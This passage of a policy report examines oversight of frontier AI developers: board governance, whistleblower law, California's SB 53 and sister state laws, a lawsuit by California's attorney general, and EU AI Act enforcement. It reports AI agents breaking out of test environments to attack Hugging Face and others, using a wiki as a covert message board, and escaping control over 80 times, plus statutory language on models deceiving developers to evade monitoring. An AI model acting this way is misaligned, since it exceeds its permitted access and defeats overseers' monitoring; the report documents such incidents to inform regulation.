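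The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman throughout, but it could not make people work for his replacement. Microsoft had the computers and broad rights to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much the same work there. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. That might have been defensible if the work had stopped along with the company, but the staff were about to move to Microsoft, where the work probably would have continued.

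Two of the directors who left, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, defended the dismissal in *The Economist* in May 2024. They concluded that companies cannot reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit and that governments have to regulate them. Toner also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

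The board's critics blame its conduct, since it had not prepared the staff or the main investor and offered them no evidence when they asked. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, rejected Toner and McCauley's account. They relied on a law firm's review, which found that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's behaviour did not require his removal. The review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety.

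A better explanation might have won over some employees, but it would not have removed Microsoft's offer or their financial interest in Altman's return. The crisis is weaker evidence about what would happen if directors stopped a particular model and published the test results that alarmed them. Some of the staff who defended Altman might well have supported that decision.

### What employees may disclose, and to whom

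Employees often know about a problem before the directors do, but until 2024 OpenAI discouraged those who left from speaking out. In May that year, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused even though the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company then released former employees from the promise.

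The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up such agreements and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted to be able to go public without retaliation if those channels failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections, which focus on illegal activity, were not enough because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

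California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. The main protections now available to employees of frontier developers are these:

| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate or correct the problem |
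| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A suspected breach of the law | A public agency, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, including contractors and former staff | A breach of the AI Act | The company, public authorities and, under certain conditions, the public |
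| US Sarbanes–Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies | Suspected fraud against shareholders | A federal agency, Congress or a superior |

SB 53 is unusual because it protects warnings about conduct that may be legal. But the danger must amount to a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The protection may not cover engineers outside the safety teams, and it does not cover anyone who goes to a newspaper.

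Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal costs. But the whistleblower provisions do not require the company to fix the reported problem.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

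Months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations, two employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to keep the models' release on schedule. According to the two employees, OpenAI added no security measures. The New York Times, which had seen the messages, reported this on 29 September 2026. The story also ran in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

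An ignored warning is easy to find after an accident, and a large company receives many that come to nothing, but these employees had identified the right weakness. Later signs pointed the same way. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. The article is based on the company's own technical account of the breach.

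Some OpenAI staff had taken their concerns about the company's security to the board. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on five people familiar with the matter, these complaints began before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They were more about theft and spying than about how models behaved. For example, anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some employees came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

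OpenAI disputes that it neglects such warnings. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the New York Times story. He acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its safety practices faster and said it had slowed some development. Another spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters the company invests heavily in security. One of the Reuters sources said that in August OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

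OpenAI also withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the day before the New York Times published its story. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. 凤凰网 attributes the decision to safety concerns that researchers had raised. So OpenAI's executives can listen to a warning, at least when the company is already under public scrutiny. By then OpenAI was also dealing with new cases of models reaching the internet without permission, and had paused training of its most advanced models. The two employees who wrote months earlier had only their own judgement to argue against a release date.

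SB 53 would probably have done little for the employees. An email to an executive counts as a disclosure to a superior, but poor monitoring of a test is hard to present as a specific danger of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The employees would have had a better claim if OpenAI had promised such monitoring in its published framework, because breaking that promise would violate the law. Even then, the law would have protected their jobs but would not have required the executives to change the test. The attorney general could have intervened, but only after someone told his office.

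In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, calls for new management and argues that the board should be liable if it does nothing. Personal liability would give directors a reason to ask about warnings before an accident, but also a reason to avoid learning about them unless the law required staff to send them to the board.

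### How a stock market listing changes the pressure

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. It began trading on 19 November 2026, valued at about $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Its new shareholders have little formal power over the board. The company has five classes of common stock and sold only one of them, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Nasdaq also exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee because the trust controls most board seats, and KSL reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the company's nominating committee.

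Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other interests alongside those of shareholders, which protects them if they want to put safety before profit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis drew a comparison with Twitter. He argued that Elon Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had distrusted him. But directors of a public benefit corporation also have wide leeway to decide what counts as a benefit to humanity, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks the real test will come when that benefit becomes costly.

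Financial pressure can still influence directors whom investors cannot remove. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it would struggle to meet without fast growth. He reads the prospectus as a claim that the company will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and as a sign that it would not slow down on its own. Anthropic delayed a training run on its own a month later, so he may have underestimated its willingness to accept some loss.

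A stock market listing can also help outsiders hold directors to the company's mission. Under Delaware law, shareholders who want to sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose normally need 2 per cent of its shares, which would cost $30 billion at Anthropic's value. If the company is listed, they need only $2 million worth. However, courts give directors wide latitude in these cases, and only shareholders can sue.

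The listing gives employees the protection of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which could cover someone who reports that the company has misled investors about safety. It also makes their shares easier to sell. Staff at a private company usually need its cooperation to sell their shares, and this was part of OpenAI's leverage over people who left. Once any initial restrictions on sales have ended, a former Anthropic employee can sell on the open market and then criticise the company. Current employees would still lose the shares they have yet to earn if they resigned in protest.

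## State transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 was the first to take effect, on 1 January 2026, so most of the evidence about how such laws work comes from there. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, the state concluded that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The attorney general sued OpenAI four months later, but the laws cited on the complaint's title page are much older than SB 53.

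### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model above its compute threshold. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has little revenue is exempt from those duties, however dangerous its model may be.

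A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and incident response. The law sets no minimum for any of them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks. A company could apparently satisfy the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it doesn't use any.

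A developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only include basic product information, such as contact details, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. They can put this in a system card, the technical document that labs already tend to publish with a new model. A company may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes its reasons and keeps the full text for five years, though the statute does not specify who may ask to see it.

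Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can file reports too. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

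Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under these provisions. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident owes nothing under it. The statute gives no official the power to stop a training run or recall a model.

### How New York and Illinois differ

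Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to oversee developers. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes passing confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already have.

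Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026. Statutes there normally take effect on the 1 January after they pass, which would be the same day as New York's. The main difference from the California and New York laws is that Illinois requires large developers to have an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Campaigners had failed to get audits into either earlier law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois and California bar their cities from making their own frontier AI rules, while New York's law does not address this.

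MultiState finds the three laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement otherwise nearly identical, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". Brookings, a think tank, also expects something close to a national standard, because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices for different states. If that is right, the Illinois audit could matter well beyond Illinois, because the auditor would be examining how a company handles the same models it sells everywhere else. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

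### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

Ziosi and colleagues defend a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and the state checks their claims. The phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Brookings also says the law provides continuous oversight through yearly reviews of the framework, quarterly summaries for the state and incident reports. In the AEI report, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

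Besides more capacity to evaluate models, Ziosi and colleagues want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to deal with the problems that recursive self-improvement could bring. They also consider several basic questions unsettled, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. If a law requires a framework without settling how detailed it must be, a company that prefers not to say much may disclose very little.

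SB 53 also relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they do. Officials receive summaries that companies write, and the law gives them no power to test a model or enter a laboratory. Anyone who suspects that a company isn't following its framework has to rely mostly on what the company has published. Illinois has gone further than California by bringing in an auditor.

### Complaints that companies broke their own rules

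The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The group argued that this rating should have triggered safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

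OpenAI replied that it had complied. It admitted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the judgment of its internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It also said, however, that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

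Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it. SB 53 contains no such rule, and its exception for good-faith statements may help a company that misreads its own framework. A vague framework is therefore safer for a company than a precise one. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

Google faced a similar complaint the same month. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, sets out the Midas Project's case. On 12 February Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its model Gemini 3. The update scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations after a "material increase in performance". The company first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then that it had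 carried out additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. The evidence is circumstantial, and even if Gallagher is right, SB 53 would not necessarily have helped, because large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide when a modified model needs a new report.

The clearest breach Gallagher describes happened before SB 53 became law. In August 2025, xAI adopted a limit of 50 per cent on a test of dishonesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent, and said the limit did not apply to a coding model. Under SB 53, the attorney general could now ask a court to decide whether a company's framework really contained such an exception. Nobody has yet shown that the law has made this behaviour rarer.

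### Rewriting the framework

Under SB 53, a company can change an inconvenient framework instead of violating it, as long as it explains the change within 30 days. It doesn't have to publish the change first, so it might weaken a safeguard, release a model under the new rule, and explain the change weeks later. A court would have to decide whether the old version still bound the company in the meantime. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires little more than that a company follow a voluntary plan and describe it honestly, "changing it as needed".

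In the law's defence, rewriting a framework publicly can damage a company's reputation. Journalists, customers and rivals can compare the two versions, and the company's justification must be truthful because the ban on misleading statements covers it too. Without the law, a company could drop a commitment and hope nobody noticed. OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex gives this argument some support. OpenAI could have openly amended its framework before the release, but it defended a disputed reading of the old text, perhaps because an amendment just before a launch would have looked bad.

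Withdrawing a promise does not seem to hurt a company much, though. Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause in February 2026, to loud criticism, and raised a record sum from investors nine months later. According to Gallagher, Anthropic had published a second document for legal purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework, just before SB 53 took effect. This framework defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The promise to pause was in the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary, so SB 53 apparently did not require Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic can abandon that policy whenever it likes, but it can't lie about it, since the ban on misleading statements covers everything it says about managing catastrophic risk.

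This also limits how much audits can help. Gallagher points out that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the document is so easy to comply with. The article recommends a system like financial reporting, where an independent board writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed something similar for AI, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private bodies compete to work out the technical methods.

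Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report and has since joined OpenAI, considers it a strength that SB 53 prescribes so little. He argues that policymakers cannot define the best standards for a technology that changes this fast. Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical details. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone other than the companies could write them, and no institution has yet tried.

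### The incident that fell outside the law

The Hugging Face attack was the first serious test of SB 53's incident reporting. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state believes the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain this view.

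| What counts as a critical safety incident | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or theft or alteration of them, that leads to death or injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage | No reported harm on this scale |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
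| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

Three of the four categories apply only if someone is hurt or property damage is enormous. Only the last could cover a near miss, and it depends on the company first making a judgement about risk. This is a strange design for a reporting system meant for early warning. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because near misses are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

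Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. That requirement might well have covered the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack demonstrably increased the risk.

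SB 53's reporting system has not yet given the public any information about incidents, because individual reports are exempt from California's public records law and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. However, the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

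### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. He alleges that they knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it.

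The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers conditions that harm or endanger the community at large, such as a polluted river. The title page does not cite SB 53, but a breach of SB 53 could still matter in the case because the unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice. The older laws allow Bonta to ask for more than SB 53 does. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

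The suit also raises doubts about how well officials can verify what companies report. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, had strengthened its safeguards and would continue to work with the attorney general. No court has ruled on these claims. If the state's account is accurate, OpenAI withheld most of what the state wanted to know while under formal investigation, and a company that only files quarterly summaries could withhold at least as much.

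### The penalty in proportion

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million equals a little under eight minutes of that revenue, and New York's $3 million penalty for a repeat violation equals about 23 minutes. If Anthropic had violated SB 53 once on each of the quarter's 92 days and paid the maximum each time, the penalties would have totalled $92 million, or about 0.5 per cent of its revenue.

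A penalty deters a company only if it is larger than what the company expects to gain from the violation. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $185 million a day. If releasing a model early raised that by 1 per cent for one day, the company would gain $1.85 million, which is more than it would lose by paying the maximum penalty, even if it were certain to be caught. This comparison is crude because revenue is not profit and a court might find several violations in one release. The statute doesn't explain how to count violations.

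A company that is sued also has to hand over documents, answer questions from journalists and, if it is listed, warn its investors. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations are enough to reach $1 million. A court may treat each misled customer as a separate violation, so a company with hundreds of millions of users could face much larger penalties than under SB 53.

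California's leaders now want to strengthen SB 53. Two days after Bonta sued, Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and emergency authority to shut AI systems down (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Mowshowitz (2026, *RTFB*) thinks the bill has technical faults but would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been". He expects a similar version to pass.

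### The federal attempt to override state laws

Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption, and by its own terms SB 53 gives way to any federal law that does so. President Trump's administration has wanted such a law since 2025. It argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow innovation and be especially hard on start-ups, according to *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* from UC Davis.

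The argument is stronger for AI laws in general than for these three, which are nearly identical and place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. All three let developers meet some of their duties by following an equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In California, this option applies to incident reporting. A developer that chooses it but fails to meet the federal standard has broken state law. The three laws may diverge, however, since Illinois has already added audits and California is considering much more.

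Congress has rejected preemption twice. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That autumn, supporters tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general objected (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and the attempt failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. In August, KPMG (2026) still described a challenge to some state AI laws as a possibility.

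The White House followed with a legislative framework in March 2026. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus*, notes that the administration has named New York's RAISE Act among the "woke" state laws it considers dangerous. Gallagher objects that the framework would remove state rules without proposing federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks. If Congress adopted it in that form, frontier developers would return to roughly the voluntary system they had before SB 53.

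As of early December 2026, the state laws remain in place. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would set up a federal framework and suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Nobody has formally introduced it, and the next Congress begins on 3 January, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). As written, the draft could block some of the testing and control requirements that California's legislators proposed in early December, if Congress passed it.

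## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

Unlike California's SB 53, the European Union's AI Act lets officials take a model off the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. By early December the Commission had requested information from OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of other developers, but had not fined any developer or restricted any model.

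### Duties for models with systemic risk

The Act became law in 2024. Most of it deals with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, but one chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. A company that offers such a model in the EU must document it, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These rules apply wherever the company is headquartered, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out.

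The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 55 requires their developers to do four things:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
- maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

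The article does not define how much risk is too much or how long a delay is undue. The Act leaves such details to technical standards and, until those are ready, to a code of practice.

### The code of practice, step by step

Independent experts drafted the code, which was published on 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, but those that refuse must show it some other way. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and the third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to those with systemic risk.

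Under the third chapter, a company first writes a safety framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and give a copy, with few or no redactions, to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. While developing the model, the company must also run lighter tests at points it has set in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.

The company then identifies the risks. It must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. The compulsory list adds to what companies' voluntary policies cover. Anthropic's policy, for example, has no threshold for cyberattacks.

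For each risk, the company tests the model, works through how harm could happen, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. The testers must try to draw out the model's full abilities. Independent outside evaluators must also take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a lot because there are so few evaluators.

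Next the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must define levels of risk in advance, mostly by what a model can do, and leave a safety margin. If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it before going ahead, which can mean holding back a release or withdrawing a model already on sale. This resembles Anthropic's former promise to pause, though each company still sets its own limit on acceptable risk.

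The company must also put safeguards in place. Its security must account for outside attackers and insiders, including some insiders Anthropic had excluded from its own standard.

By the time it releases the model, the company sends the AI Office a model report with the test results, the safeguards and its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. It may send the full report up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim one. It must update the report when the risk changes materially, but Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that the company itself decides which changes are material.

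The remaining commitments assign responsibility for risk within the company, require it to keep records and set deadlines for reporting serious incidents:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due after the company learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
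| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The second row covers more than SB 53 does, because a serious breach is reportable even if nobody is hurt.

About two dozen companies were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list. Meta and the Chinese developers still have to obey the Act if they offer models in Europe.

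### From a request for documents to a recall

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Cornelißen (2026) describes the Commission's current powers in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

The AI Office can demand documents and information under Article 91. If these aren't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the company must give the evaluators access. The rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they cover the technical means of access, the choice of experts and a company's right to answer preliminary findings.

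The Commission can order a company under Article 93 to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It will usually hold a structured dialogue first, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This could produce a remedy faster than a contested order, but it also lets the company negotiate the terms.

The ceiling for a fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company earning $68 billion a year, which is Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, the ceiling would be

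0.03 × $68 billion = $2.04 billion,

or about eleven days' revenue, compared with eight minutes' for SB 53's maximum penalty. If releasing a model early raised revenue by 1 per cent, the company would need three years to make an extra $2.04 billion.

The Act bases the maximum fine on revenue from the previous financial year, which helps fast-growing companies. If the company's revenue had been a quarter as much the year before, or $17 billion, its maximum fine would be $510 million. The Commission may also set a fine far below the maximum, and must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

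A company can also be fined for refusing access to a model or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information. A company that answered the EU's requests the way California's attorney general says OpenAI answered his subpoenas would therefore risk a fine.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Cornelißen writes that more than 30 companies received a request, most of which had not already been talking to the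 office informally. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

By then the two companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. On 5 September OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when OpenAI had filed it. The date matters because the Act requires a report without undue delay, and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks.

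On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for such developers "to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

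In October the office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Lawyers told reporters that the exemption for research and testing covers such incidents. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reports the opposing argument that the companies may have failed to assess risk properly during internal research.

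The Commission also has a scientific panel of independent experts, who can warn it about systemic risks. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October on loss of control, recursive self-improvement and how well people can monitor models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Its members then contributed questions for the two companies. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the office asked about every instance in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result.

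These are good questions. Asking for "every instance" is especially useful, because the public knows of only a few of the more than 80 cases OpenAI has admitted to California. But the answers are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they are complete.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. Stanciuc quotes a Commission spokesperson saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had therefore used only the mildest of them, though it had threatened to use the strongest. Investigations normally start with documents, so this does not yet show that the Commission is timid, but OpenAI and Anthropic each released new models in the meantime.

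### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called the planned changes to the AI Act "targeted" and expected them to ease the burden on companies (Kroet, 2025, *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*). The changes took effect in the summer of 2026.

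The omnibus amendments mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit and policing. Those rules were due in August 2026 and will instead apply in stages in 2027 and 2028. The amendments left the duties for general-purpose models in force, and Lawfare found that the proposed delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over the developers of those models.

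A small firm that sells software for sorting job applications has at least another year to prepare, while the developers of the most capable models must comply now. This is the right priority for reducing catastrophic risk. But the delay showed companies that the EU will postpone its rules under pressure, and a developer facing an order that is expensive to follow might reasonably press for a delay too.

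### Too weak, or too heavy?

Critics who want stricter enforcement complain first about vagueness. The code is much more specific than Article 55, but companies still write their own acceptance criteria and run most of the tests. In an open letter also signed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

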